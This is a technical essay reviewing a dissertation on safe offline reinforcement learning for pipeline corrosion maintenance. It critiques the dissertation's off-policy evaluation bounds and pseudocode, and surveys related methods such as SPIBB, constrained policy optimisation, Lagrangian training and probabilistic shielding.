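Coating is the cheapest protection at these prices, at about 1.3 per month of full protection. Pigging costs 3.5 and protects the pipe for only half the month, and inhibitor costs 13. With the dissertation's discount factor of 0.99, an operator who coated a new pipe and recoated it every five years would earn a return of about 315 over 30 years, with almost no corrosion. An operator could find this rule without any learning algorithm, so it is a useful baseline for the agent.

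The behaviour policy is much worse, with an average return of 44. It mostly does nothing while the pipe is nearly new, applies inhibitor once corrosion is moderate and coats the pipe when corrosion is severe. But its choices are partly random, and in any month when the pipe is corroding it has a 2% to 2.5% chance of replacing the pipe, whatever its condition. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki introduces this policy as a relatively good one suggested by experts, but later says she made it imprudent on purpose. An agent could do much better just by not replacing sound pipes.

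She generated 1,050 episodes for training and 450 for evaluation. Training uses batches of episodes, all cut to the length of the shortest, so she dropped 56 episodes that lasted less than ten months. The remaining 994 last about ten years on average, a third of the maximum. The networks are tiny by current standards. The actor has two hidden layers, of 6 and 12 units, and 173 adjustable parameters.

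The simulator satisfies most of the six assumptions by design, but not quite the third. The agent can't tell from the three numbers when a coating will wear out, so two coated pipes can be in the same state even though one has nearly five years of protection left and the other has a month. The effect is probably small here, because the agent can recoat the pipe as soon as corrosion resumes. On a real pipeline, inspections would also be less frequent and less accurate.

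### How strict the filters were

The expert's hazard zone rules out both doing nothing and pigging when corrosion is severe. The dissertation's text defines "severe" as 60% of the wall thickness, but the formula also requires the corroded patch to be at least 60% of its maximum length. The zone therefore excludes a short patch that is 79% of the way through the wall and about to leak. Long patches should also be rare. Length grows at a steady rate in the simulator, so reaching 60% of the 40-year maximum would take 24 years of unchecked growth, and an unmaintained pipe fails long before that. The zone probably mattered only for very old pipes, if at all.

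The data-span rule was even more permissive. All possible states fit inside a cube with sides of length 1, and Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki set the distance threshold to half the cube's diagonal, √3/2 or about 0.87. No point in the cube is farther than that from its centre, so with a single record at the centre, the rule would permit an action in every possible state.

Real states are even closer together, because the monthly increase in depth is always small, so they lie almost flat on one face of the cube. If the only record of doing nothing came from a brand-new pipe, the rule would still allow the agent to do nothing when corrosion had removed 70% of the wall's thickness and reached half its maximum length, because the distance between the two states is 0.86.

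The records in this test were also plentiful. Whenever the pipe is corroding, the behaviour policy takes each of the five actions at least 2% of the time, so every action has records across the whole region the policy visited. With such a loose threshold, the rule can hardly have barred anything, and the agent would almost never hand over to a human.

The behaviour policy always does nothing when the pipe isn't corroding, so an exact version of the rule would stop the agent from wasting money on a pipe with an intact coating. The distance version allows this spending because a coated pipe is very close to one that is corroding slowly. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki knew the behaviour policy's exact probabilities but chose the distance version because operators seldom have them. She notes that the threshold may take several experiments to set. A threshold based on the typical gap between neighbouring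 records would have tested the idea better.

### What pretraining added

To compare learning methods, Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki paused training every 50 updates and ran the current policy for three simulated lifetimes. She notes that this evaluation would be impossible on a real pipeline and is not part of the algorithm. The pretrained actor-critic agent got worse at first, then reached an average return of 196 after 3,000 updates and stayed near 190 until training ended at 4,000. The same agent with random starting weights made no progress for 1,000 updates and ended fluctuating between 24 and 91. A dueling double Q-network, which has no actor, started near −250 and finished at 53. Only the pretrained agent clearly beat the behaviour policy's average of 44.

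Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki concludes that pretraining makes better use of the same data. That is plausible, since an imitator starts with a workable policy rather than a random network. But she shows one curve per method and mentions no repeats with other seeds, and each point on a curve averages only three lifetimes. The pretrained agent also had more training, because its 4,000 updates don't include those used to train the imitator and the first version of the critic. The library record for her dissertation lists no accompanying data, so anyone repeating the runs has to rebuild the simulator first.

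Even the best agent earned much less than the 315 available from routine recoating. The records seem to have limited its performance. When she repeated the experiment with records from a better behaviour policy, the newly learned policy averaged 295.

In the earlier article, Mahmoodzadeh and colleagues let a simple table-based Q-learning agent practise freely over 1,000 simulated lifetimes, with a slightly higher reward for survival. It learned to do nothing until corrosion was moderately severe and then to recoat the pipe every five years. It had no failures in 20 test lifetimes, and its monthly costs were 58% lower than with the best of 12 fixed maintenance schedules. However, the fixed schedules were a weak comparison, because none coated the pipe more than once in ten years. Nobody could let an untrained agent practise like this on a real pipeline.

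### Failures in 50 simulated lifetimes

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki tested safety by simulating 50 lifetimes under each policy. The behaviour policy had six failures (five leaks and a burst). The trained network had two leaks without the filters and no failures with them. Filtering reduced the average return from 193 to 187, and she concludes that it made the agent safer with little loss of return.

Fifty lifetimes without a failure are too few to support this. The 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is still about 5.8%, because a policy that failed that often would have a 5% chance of completing all 50 without one. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 such sections of pipe could expect about 58 to fail.

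The difference between two failures and none is also weak evidence that the filters helped. If the filters had no effect and two of the 100 lifetimes would have failed anyway, both would be in the unfiltered group about 25% of the time. Given how little the filters seem to bar, chance is a reasonable explanation. The small drop in return may also be chance, since the filtered policy averaged 190 in a later, larger batch. There is stronger evidence that the filtered policy is safer than the behaviour policy. If the two were equally safe, all six failures would occur under the behaviour policy only about 1.3% of the time.

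Counting failures per lifetime also ignores how long each lifetime was, so failures per year of service would be a fairer measure. Replacement ends an episode, so a policy that replaced every pipe after a month would have a perfect safety record. The filtered policy's high return rules out such early replacement. But the behaviour policy benefits from counting per lifetime, because its random replacements remove many pipes before they have time to fail. If its lifetimes in this test were as long as those in the training records, its six failures occurred in only about 500 years of service.

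Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki later simulated 450 lifetimes under the filtered policy to check its average return. These simulations could easily have provided a better safety test as well. If none had ended in failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would have dropped to about 0.7%. But she reports only the returns, which still include a smaller cluster of poor results that could be early replacements or failures.

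## Judging a new policy from old records

The operator of a real pipeline can't run a new policy for 450 lifetimes to find out how good it is, so Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's approval rule has to rely entirely on records of the old policy's decisions. Off-policy evaluation is the problem of judging a new policy from such records.

*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts the methods into four groups. Model-based methods learn a simulator from the records and run the new policy in it. Direct methods fit a critic to the records and use its estimate of the starting state's value. Importance sampling keeps the recorded returns but changes how much each one counts. Doubly robust methods start from a fitted critic and correct it with reweighted records. The dissertation uses importance sampling because a confidence bound on a fitted critic depends on several unknown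 properties of the environment, and allowing for all of them makes the bound very loose.

### Reweighting the records

The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes τ. Multiplying and dividing each term by the episode's probability under the behaviour policy leaves the sum unchanged:

J(π_new) = Σ P_new(τ) G(τ) = Σ P_behaviour(τ) · [P_new(τ) / P_behaviour(τ)] · G(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over the behaviour policy's episodes, which the operator has, with each return multiplied by the weight in brackets. Both probabilities contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel, so the weight W is the product of the importance ratios of the episode's actions and can be computed without knowing how the environment works. The method requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, which the exact version of the data-span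 rule ensures.

Take the worn machine again, with one decision per episode, worth 12 for a repair and 8 for a wait. If the behaviour policy repairs 20% of the time and the new policy 60%, the weights are 3 and 0.5. Ten records with two repairs and eight waits give

(2 × 3 × 12 + 8 × 0.5 × 8) / 10 = 10.4

which is exactly the new policy's expected return. But a sample with three repairs and seven waits gives 13.6, more than any episode can earn.

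Weighted importance sampling avoids such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. In the unlucky sample the weights add up to 12.5, and the estimate falls to 10.9. This method is biased, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate. With only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded return, which averages 8.8, the *old* policy's expected return.

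The per-decision form multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because an action can't affect earlier rewards. Later ratios average 1, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the expected value. This helps with a pipeline, which earns something every month, but not when the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

The dissertation combines both ideas. If W_t is the product of an episode's first t ratios, the estimate is

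Ĵ = Σ over steps t of γ^(t−1) · (Σ W_t r_t) / (Σ W_t)

where the inner sums run over episodes. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki takes this form from Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier doctoral dissertation. Like the simpler weighted estimate, it is biased, but it approaches the true value as the number of records grows.

### What happens over 360 steps

Small differences between policies compound over a long episode. Suppose the old policy picks actions A and B equally often, and the new one picks A 60% of the time. Each A then multiplies a record's weight by 1.2, and each B multiplies it by 0.8. A typical 360-step record contains 180 of each, so its weight is 0.96¹⁸⁰, or about 0.0006. A typical episode under the new policy contains 216 A's and would have a weight of about 1,400, but the old policy produces an episode with at least that many A's about once in 11,000. A record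 consisting entirely of A's would have a weight of about 3 × 10²⁸.

The average weight is still exactly 1, but its standard deviation grows from 0.8 after 12 steps to about 10 after 120 and about 1,160 after 360. An operator with 450 full-length records has roughly a 4% chance of having even one that resembles a typical episode of the new policy. The unweighted estimate will usually be close to zero and occasionally enormous. The weighted estimate stays within reasonable limits, but it may rest on one or two episodes.

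Steier describes the general problem as coverage, or how well the records represent the states the new policy would visit. If the records miss some of those states entirely, no amount of data from the same source can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. He advises operators with poor coverage to report a range for the new policy's return and delay deployment until they have more data.

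### Three lower bounds

A 90% lower confidence bound is computed from the data by a rule whose result exceeds the true value at most 10% of the time. The dissertation calculates three such bounds and reports the highest.

The empirical Bernstein bound applies to n independent estimates that all lie between known limits a and b. If their average is X̄ and their variance V, the bound is

X̄ − 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

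where δ is the error rate. The middle term is a charge for disasters that the sample happens to lack. It depends on the range even if every estimate is identical.

That range is a serious obstacle for unweighted importance sampling, because weights of 10²⁸ make the middle term enormous. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) solved this by rescaling each return to lie between 0 and 1, multiplying it by its weight, and replacing any result above a cap with the cap. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With a cap of 10, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.1, the middle term is 0.07. They choose the cap using a small part of the records and calculate the bound from the rest.

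Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki instead uses weighted estimates, which need no cap because they span about the same range as the returns. A weighted estimate only makes sense for a group of episodes, so she splits her 450 reserved episodes into 90 batches of five and treats each batch's estimate as one data point. Strictly, this bounds the average five-episode estimate, which is biased, rather than the new policy's return. Larger batches would reduce the bias but leave fewer data points. With nine batches of 50, the Bernstein bound's middle term would be about 1,200, nearly the whole range of possible returns.

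She sets that range at −898 to 486. The upper limit is the return from a pipe that survives 30 years without maintenance. The lower limit is the return from one that bursts after four years without maintenance, the worst of several scenarios she considered. Returns could fall below that limit, since a pipe could also burst after the operator had spent money on it.

The Anderson–Massart bound needs only the lower limit, but it assumes that all the estimates come from the same distribution. With 90 estimates and δ = 0.1, it moves the top 12.9% of the distribution down to the lower limit, in case the sample contains too many high values. If all 90 estimates were 227, the bound would be 82, compared with 118 for the Bernstein bound.

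The bootstrap bound uses no limits. The computer draws 90 estimates at random from the original 90, with repeats allowed, and averages them. It does this 200 times and sorts the averages. A basic bootstrap reports the value that exceeds the lowest 10% of them. The BCa version ("bias-corrected and accelerated") adjusts that position if the data are skewed. The result is usually much closer to the average than the other two bounds, but it is only approximately a 90% bound, and only if the sample looks like the population. A rare catastrophe that is missing from the records can't appear in any resample. The dissertation defends the method by citing its popularity in medical research.

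### The bounds against the measured returns

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki carried out the whole procedure with three behaviour policies: the original, a better one and a worse one. She had a simulator, so she could then run each new policy for 450 lifetimes and see what it earned.

| Behaviour policy | Its average return | Estimate for new policy | Reported 90% lower bound | New policy's measured average |
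|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44 | 227 | 223.37 | 190.02 |
| Better | 210 | 304 | 296.92 | 295.13 |
| Worse | −93 | 175 | 150.02 | 82.75 |

The new policy was far better than the old one each time, so every approval was correct. However, the lower bound was above the measured average in all three experiments.

With the better behaviour policy, the excess is 1.8, which could easily be sampling error in the 450 test lifetimes. The other two excesses are too large for that. Individual returns would need a standard deviation of about 350 for the excess of 33 in the original experiment to equal two standard errors. The excess of 67 with the worse policy would require a standard deviation above 700, which is impossible within her own limits. A correct 90% bound would fail in at least two of three experiments only about 3% of the time.

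This matters when a policy must meet an absolute standard. If the original pipeline had required a return of at least 200, an operator relying on the bound of 223 would have approved a policy that earns 190.

Several features of the method could be responsible. Reporting the highest of three 90% bounds can raise the error rate from 10% to 30%, because the result is wrong whenever any of them is too high. The usual remedy is to allow each bound an error rate of 3.3%. But the bootstrap bound was the highest every time, by at least 170, so the other two did not affect the result. Neither ever exceeded the measured average.

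The bias of small batches doesn't explain the excess either. It normally pulls an estimate towards the old policy's return, which was lower in all three experiments.

The estimates were also too high, by 37, 9 and 92, which is a more basic problem. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki calls the accuracy unsatisfactory when the behaviour policy is poor, and suggests that the weights explode or vanish because the two policies are so different. That would explain large errors, but not why all three estimates were too high.

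Her pseudocode suggests a reason. At each step, it divides by the total weight of the episodes still running, whereas her formula divides by the total weight of all episodes. The pseudocode's averages for later months therefore include only the pipes that haven't failed. Suppose two episodes have equal weights and there is no discounting. One ends in a leak in the first month (−480), and the other earns 5 in each of ten months. The true average is −215. The pseudocode gives −237.5 for the first month and 5 for each of the other nine, a total of −192.5. This is 22.5 too high because the failed pipe should count as zero in those nine months.

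More data wouldn't remove this bias. If a tenth of the new policy's episodes end early and the rest go on to earn 300, the estimate will be about 30 too high. The observed errors are also consistent with this bias, since the estimate was most accurate where the new policy had almost no poor episodes and least accurate where many of its episodes still ended with returns around −110.

The figure of −192.5 holds only if the calculation includes the last reward of each episode. The printed condition leaves that reward out, which would remove every leak, burst and replacement from the estimate. The bootstrap pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. Its last line adds a small positive correction to the sample average instead of starting from a low value in the sorted list, so its "lower bound" can never be below the average. The program that produced the results may have been correct even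 if the pseudocode is not. But in the experiment with the worse behaviour policy, the reported lower bound for that policy is −90.52, higher than its own average of −93, which suggests that the program may have had the bootstrap mistake too.

The printed Bernstein bounds, by contrast, appear too low. The bound for the original experiment is 20.69, about 206 below the estimate. With a range of 1,384, 90 batches and an error rate of 0.1, the range term accounts for about 109 of that gap. The variance term would have to account for the other 97, which would require the batch estimates to have a standard deviation of about 377. For the old policy, the same calculation gives a larger standard deviation than the limits on individual returns allow. An error rate of 1% would fit all six printed Bernstein bounds, but the dissertation lists 10%. The printed bound is below the old policy's average of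 44, but a correct bound could well be higher, so this comparison is not evidence against the new policy.

### Guarantees for the choice of policy

A lower bound applies to one policy's return, while the guarantee in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies to the algorithm that proposes policies. The user sets a probability δ and a minimum return, which can be an absolute standard or the old policy's return. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy whose return is below that minimum is at most δ.

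Such a guarantee requires separate records for the final test. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) state this condition in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, and use half their records for training and half for the bound. They simulated a film recommender with 800 familiar films and 200 new ones, and required at least 95% of the old policy's performance. Conventional methods often fell well short. The new method nearly always met the requirement, but hardly ever recommended a new film. Its training loop also checks the bound after every update and adjusts the policy accordingly, so the finished policy isn't strictly independent of the records used for the bound.

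*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also includes a version that repeats the procedure as new records arrive. The paper originally put the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the risk over ten rounds could be up to 50%. That limit would be 40% if the rounds were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown that the lower figure applies.

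When a new policy is compared with the old one, both returns are uncertain. It is better to estimate both returns from each batch, subtract the old policy's estimate from the new policy's, and find a lower bound on the average difference. If that bound is positive, the new policy is better with the stated confidence. Chance errors that affect both estimates in a batch also tend to cancel. The dissertation instead compares two separate lower bounds, which doesn't test the difference.

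Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a bound of this kind for language models. Their models generate N answers to a question, and a scoring program selects the one with the highest score. On a set of mathematics problems, the selected answer's score kept rising with N, but its accuracy could peak and then fall. They therefore calculate a lower bound on the improvement in true reward for each N and choose the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, they keep the original model. The bounds are wide enough to hold for all the candidate values of N at once, so they remain valid after the choice, though only approximately, in large samples.

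### Copying the old policy where data are scarce

Another way to avoid a bad policy is to restrict what training can change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced SPIBB, which counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must keep the old policy's probability for that action. The new policy can freely redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions.

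Suppose for some state of a pipe, the old policy does nothing 50% of the time, cleans the pipe 30%, coats it 15% and replaces it 5%. The records contain hundreds of examples of each of the first three actions but only four replacements, and the threshold is ten examples. If coating looks best, the new policy coats the pipe 95% of the time and still replaces it 5% of the time, however good or bad those four replacements looked. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant as an empirical improvement. This variant lets the policy reduce the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it would drop the replacements if they looked worse than the alternatives.

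The dissertation's data-span rule, by contrast, allows any action that has occurred even once in a similar enough state, and doesn't limit how much more often the new policy may choose it. Under SPIBB, a single lucky outcome can't make the new policy choose an action more often. But SPIBB also copies the old policy's rare mistakes, so an expert's list of forbidden actions would still be useful.

The method comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than a small margin ζ below the old policy's. The threshold has to be high enough to keep that margin small but low enough to allow the new policy to improve on the old one. The 2019 paper uses ten, which worked best in its experiments. The proof covers problems with a finite set of states, where counting is possible. Continuous states need a measure of similarity, which brings back the difficulties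 of the distance rule.

SPIBB also needs the old policy's action probabilities, which an operator may not have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar safety bounds when the algorithm estimates those probabilities from the records, again for finite problems. It cites earlier benchmarks in which SPIBB and its softer variant were significantly more reliable than competing methods and tied for the best average return.

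### Adding simulated episodes

If the records contain too few relevant episodes, an analyst could train a simulator on them and generate more. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this without assuming the simulator is accurate. Its main method, DR-PPI, trains a simulator on half of the records and runs the new policy in it many times. For each real episode in the other half, it reweights the return and subtracts the average return of simulated episodes that start from the same state. The average of these differences estimates the simulator's error, and adding it to the average simulated return corrects the result. Finally, the method swaps the two halves, repeats the process and averages the two estimates.

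If the simulator is accurate, the differences are small and the confidence interval can be narrow. The correction still removes the bias when the simulator is poor, but the interval stays wide. A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one starting state, such as a patient at a particular stage of a disease.

They tested both on inventory control, simulated sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot and real hospital records. For the hospital test, they used data from patients who received low doses of potassium to predict outcomes for those who received high doses, then compared the predictions with what happened. This is a rare check against real outcomes, although the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show.

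The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time and did so in 92% to 98% of repetitions. With 50 repetitions per test (25 for the robot), none of these results is clearly different from 95%. In the sepsis test, treating simulated episodes as real ones gave an interval only 0.008 wide that missed the true value of −0.56.

However, the correction didn't make the intervals much more useful. In the sepsis test, DR-PPI's interval was 1.19 wide, compared with 1.48 for ordinary importance sampling with a bootstrap. In the inventory test, where the true value was −429, the widths were 1,918 and 1,982. On the robot and the hospital records, ordinary importance sampling gave slightly narrower intervals. Mandyam and colleagues recommend using whichever interval is narrower, but this repeats the mistake of choosing the best of several bounds. If each interval misses the true value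 5% of the time, the narrower one could miss it up to 10% of the time.

Their method also depends on knowing the old policy. In the inventory test, that policy chose among 11 actions with equal probability, about 9% each. When the researchers changed ten of those probabilities by one percentage point, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 90% and CP-Gen's from 98% to 84%. The dissertation's imitation of the old policy could easily be off by that much.

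### Checking more than once

An ordinary confidence interval is valid when the analyst decides in advance how many records to collect. But an operator is likely to check the results each month and approve the new policy as soon as they are good enough. Bongers (2026) gives the example of someone who studies a friend's game records to see whether their own strategy would do better. If the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, it is natural to wait for more games and check again. Each check adds another opportunity for a false positive. In a standard test with a 5% error rate, checking after each of ten equal batches raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 19%.

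A confidence sequence avoids this problem. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it as a series of intervals [L_t, U_t] for which

Pr( L_t ≤ J ≤ U_t for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − α

where t counts the records so far and α is the error rate. For an ordinary interval, the probability applies to each t separately. Here it applies to all of them together, so the analyst can check as often as they like and stop at any time. The price is a wider interval at any given t. That paper applies the idea to problems with a single decision per case, such as choosing one treatment for each patient.

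Bongers and two colleagues are extending confidence sequences to problems that involve a series of decisions. They repeated a small grid game many times and counted how often each method's interval had missed the true value at any point so far. Only the confidence sequence stayed within its error rate. The method's guarantee is approximate and needs a large sample, because exact versions require assumptions that rarely hold in reinforcement learning. It covers repeated checks of one fixed policy, but not changes to the policy.

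### Training on the bound itself

Most of these methods train a policy first and then calculate a bound. In *Hi-CoLA*, Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy to have a high bound. They apply this to a bus service that follows a fixed route but can detour to pick up passengers on request. The agent decides at certain stops whether to detour.

Hi-CoLA makes many slightly altered copies of the existing policy. For each copy, it calculates a 90% lower bound from the same records, using the capped Bernstein method. It then trains a network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters, and adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. It stops when the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the records. This limit keeps the weights manageable, since the policies in each round are similar. The operator can then run the new policy, collect fresh records and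 start again.

Kang and colleagues compared policies in a simulated network with five fixed stops and four optional ones, measuring the average number of passengers served per hour in the worst 5% of outcomes. The original policy served 57.1 and Hi-CoLA 63.5. Three methods that learn from records but offer no statistical guarantee served between 60.0 and 62.0. Daedalus, the repeated version of high-confidence policy improvement, served 57.5, only slightly more than the original policy, which illustrates how little a cautious method may change. When the records came from a policy that made detours at random, Hi-CoLA still served 63.4, while one of the other methods fell from 62.0 to 55.7.

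The researchers also simulated a real bus route through a medical district in Chicago. The existing policy stayed on the main route 99% of the time, so the records contained few detours. When evaluating a policy that always took detours, each recorded detour would have a weight of up to 100. Performance improved steadily during training.

The Hi-CoLA paper describes the lower bound as a certificate for deciding whether to deploy a policy. Its experiments support the claim that Hi-CoLA finds good policies, but not that its certificates are correct. Training searches for the policy with the highest bound on one set of records, so it favours policies whose bounds are too high by luck. Errors in the network's predictions add to this problem. A bound calculated from fresh records would avoid both problems, but the paper reports no such test of the final policy. It also doesn't report how often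 the bound exceeded the policy's true performance, the comparison that exposed the fault in the dissertation's bounds.

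## Keeping unsafe actions out

An operator who rejects unsafe policies still needs a way to get a safe one. Constrained learning trains the agent to keep unsafe events within a set limit. A shield blocks dangerous actions regardless of what the agent has learned.

### A budget for unsafe events

The usual model for constrained learning is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent receives a constraint cost c(s,a) as well as a reward, and the designer sets a budget d. If J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected total cost of an episode, the task is to

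maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a collision is worth, only how many collisions are acceptable.

An ordinary decision process always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but Wei notes that constrained problems can require random choices. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or a slow route with a reward of 6 and no cost, and its budget for average cost is 1. If the robot always takes the same route, it has to take the slow one, and earns 6. If it tosses a coin to choose, it earns 8 on average and stays within budget, with an average cost of 1.

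The coin-tossing robot meets the limit on average cost but would fail both stricter kinds of limit. It incurs a cost on half its trips, so it breaks a 5% limit on the probability of any violation. A ban on violations in every state would rule out the fast route. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) criticises the constrained model for limiting only the average.

### Putting a price on cost

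The most common way to train a constrained agent is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two objectives using a multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. This works like a game in which an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those within budget.

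Training approximates this contest by alternating between the two sides. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so the opponent moves λ the other way:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d))

where Ĵ_c is the average cost in the latest batch of episodes and η is a step size. The actor needs a second critic, which learns to predict cost just as the first predicts reward:

δ_c = c + γV_c(s′) − V_c(s)

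The actor then follows the usual policy gradient, but with the combined advantage A_r − λA_c.

Take a budget of 25, a step size of 0.02 and a multiplier that starts at 0.5. In some state, cutting through a hazard has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 4. The combined advantage is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, so the actor makes the shortcut more likely. The next batch has an average cost of 40, and

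λ = 0.5 + 0.02 × (40 − 25) = 0.8

The combined advantage is now 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.2, and the actor starts to avoid the hazard. The batch after that costs 30, which is better but still over budget, so

λ = 0.8 + 0.02 × (30 − 25) = 0.9

and the combined advantage falls to −0.6.

Now suppose the cost drops to 20. The agent is within budget, but λ only falls to 0.8, so the actor keeps moving away from the hazard and the cost continues to fall. The shortcut becomes attractive again only when λ drops below 0.75. By then the cost may be far below 25, and it can climb well past 25 before λ has risen enough to stop it. The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it is highest just as the cost returns to the budget. This delay makes the cost swing around the budget, and if training stops at a peak, the finished policy will exceed the budget.

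A 2020 refinement uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering tool, to set the penalty weight. The weight then also depends on how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast the cost is rising, so it rises and falls sooner.

### Limiting each update

Joshua Achiam and three colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation in 2017 to keep the agent near its budget throughout training, not just at the end. Before each update, the algorithm predicts the new policy's cost from the old policy's cost critic:

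J_c(new) ≈ J_c(old) + [average of A_c(s,a)] / (1 − γ)

The algorithm predicts the return and cost of a new policy by averaging over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy would take. It picks the update with the best predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It also limits how much the policy can change in each update, because a policy that acts differently soon reaches different states and the prediction becomes unreliable.

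If h is the limit on each step (measured by the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), then

J_c(new) ≤ d + √(2h) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. The bound shows why small steps help, but it is very loose. With h = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the new policy could be 140 over budget. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing. It also assumes exact advantages, which a deep agent has to estimate.

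Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list constrained policy optimisation among the methods that are safe only once training has converged. They argue that an agent can't be safe while it learns unless it knows something about its environment in advance, since any untried action might be disastrous. Their method samples many versions of the environment that fit the data so far, and accepts only policies that stay within the safety limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the versions become more alike and the agent can be less cautious.

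The guarantee holds only if the true environment differs from the starting model by no more than a known amount and at least one policy is safe under every such difference. It covers the expected cost of each policy used in training, not the cost of each individual episode. The proof can require a very large number of versions, but Vignola and colleagues use far fewer in practice.

### How current methods compare

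In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of handling cost on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in another a spider has to walk with certain legs off the ground. They trained each agent for 500 million steps and called a method safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, served as a reference.

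| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, out of 24 settings | Highest reward among safe methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID control | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its safety budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the agent is over budget | 17 | 8 |
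| FOCOPS | Limits each update, like constrained policy optimisation | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the most reliably safe, but its reward was rarely high. PID control got slightly more reward but exceeded the safety budget more often. P3O most often had the highest reward among the safe RL methods, but it was unsafe in seven settings.

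The reward rankings partly reflect tuning. On a task where the robot pushes a block, lowering PPO's clipping limit from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. The safety results of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS changed much less with such settings, but they did depend on what the robot could sense. Agents that learned from camera images earned lower rewards and had more trouble staying within budget, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful from images.

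The definition of "safe" here is also loose, since an agent that spends 24 steps of every episode in a hazard zone, at a cost of 1 per step, would meet it.

### How a shield works

A constrained agent learns about danger by running into it, whereas a shield removes a dangerous action before the agent can take it.

Building one starts with a model of the dangerous part of the environment. The model specifies which states are unsafe and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can leave out anything that affects only the reward. The designer then calculates the best possible chance of staying safe after each action. Unsafe states score 0, the states the agent is trying to reach score 1, and for the rest

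Q_safe(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · V_safe(s′)

where V_safe(s′) is the highest Q_safe available in state s′.

The shield blocks every action whose Q_safe is below 1 − θ, where θ is a risk threshold. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of staying safe if it walks round a hole and a 75% chance if it cuts the corner. With a threshold of 20%, the shield blocks cutting the corner because 75% is below 80%. The shield must then replace the blocked action with another, such as the safest one available. The dissertation's hazard zone also blocks actions, but it uses an expert's list instead of calculating where each action could lead.

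A shield normally needs an accurate model, which an operator with only old records doesn't have. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the model from the records and allow for the error. The user supplies a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible. The method estimates each transition's probability and puts a margin around it:

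margin = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

Here N is the number of times that action appears in the records for that state, and δ_T is the error rate allowed for one transition. The shield then uses the most dangerous probabilities within these margins.

For example, suppose the designer accepts a 10% chance that at least one margin is wrong and divides it equally among 200 transitions, so δ_T is 0.0005. In the records, 4% of the robots that cut the corner fell into the hole and the rest reached the goal. With 50 records, the margin is 0.29 and the worst case is a 33% chance of falling, so a shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. With 1,000 records, the margin is 0.06 and the worst case is about 10%, so the shield permits it.

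### Shielding the old policy

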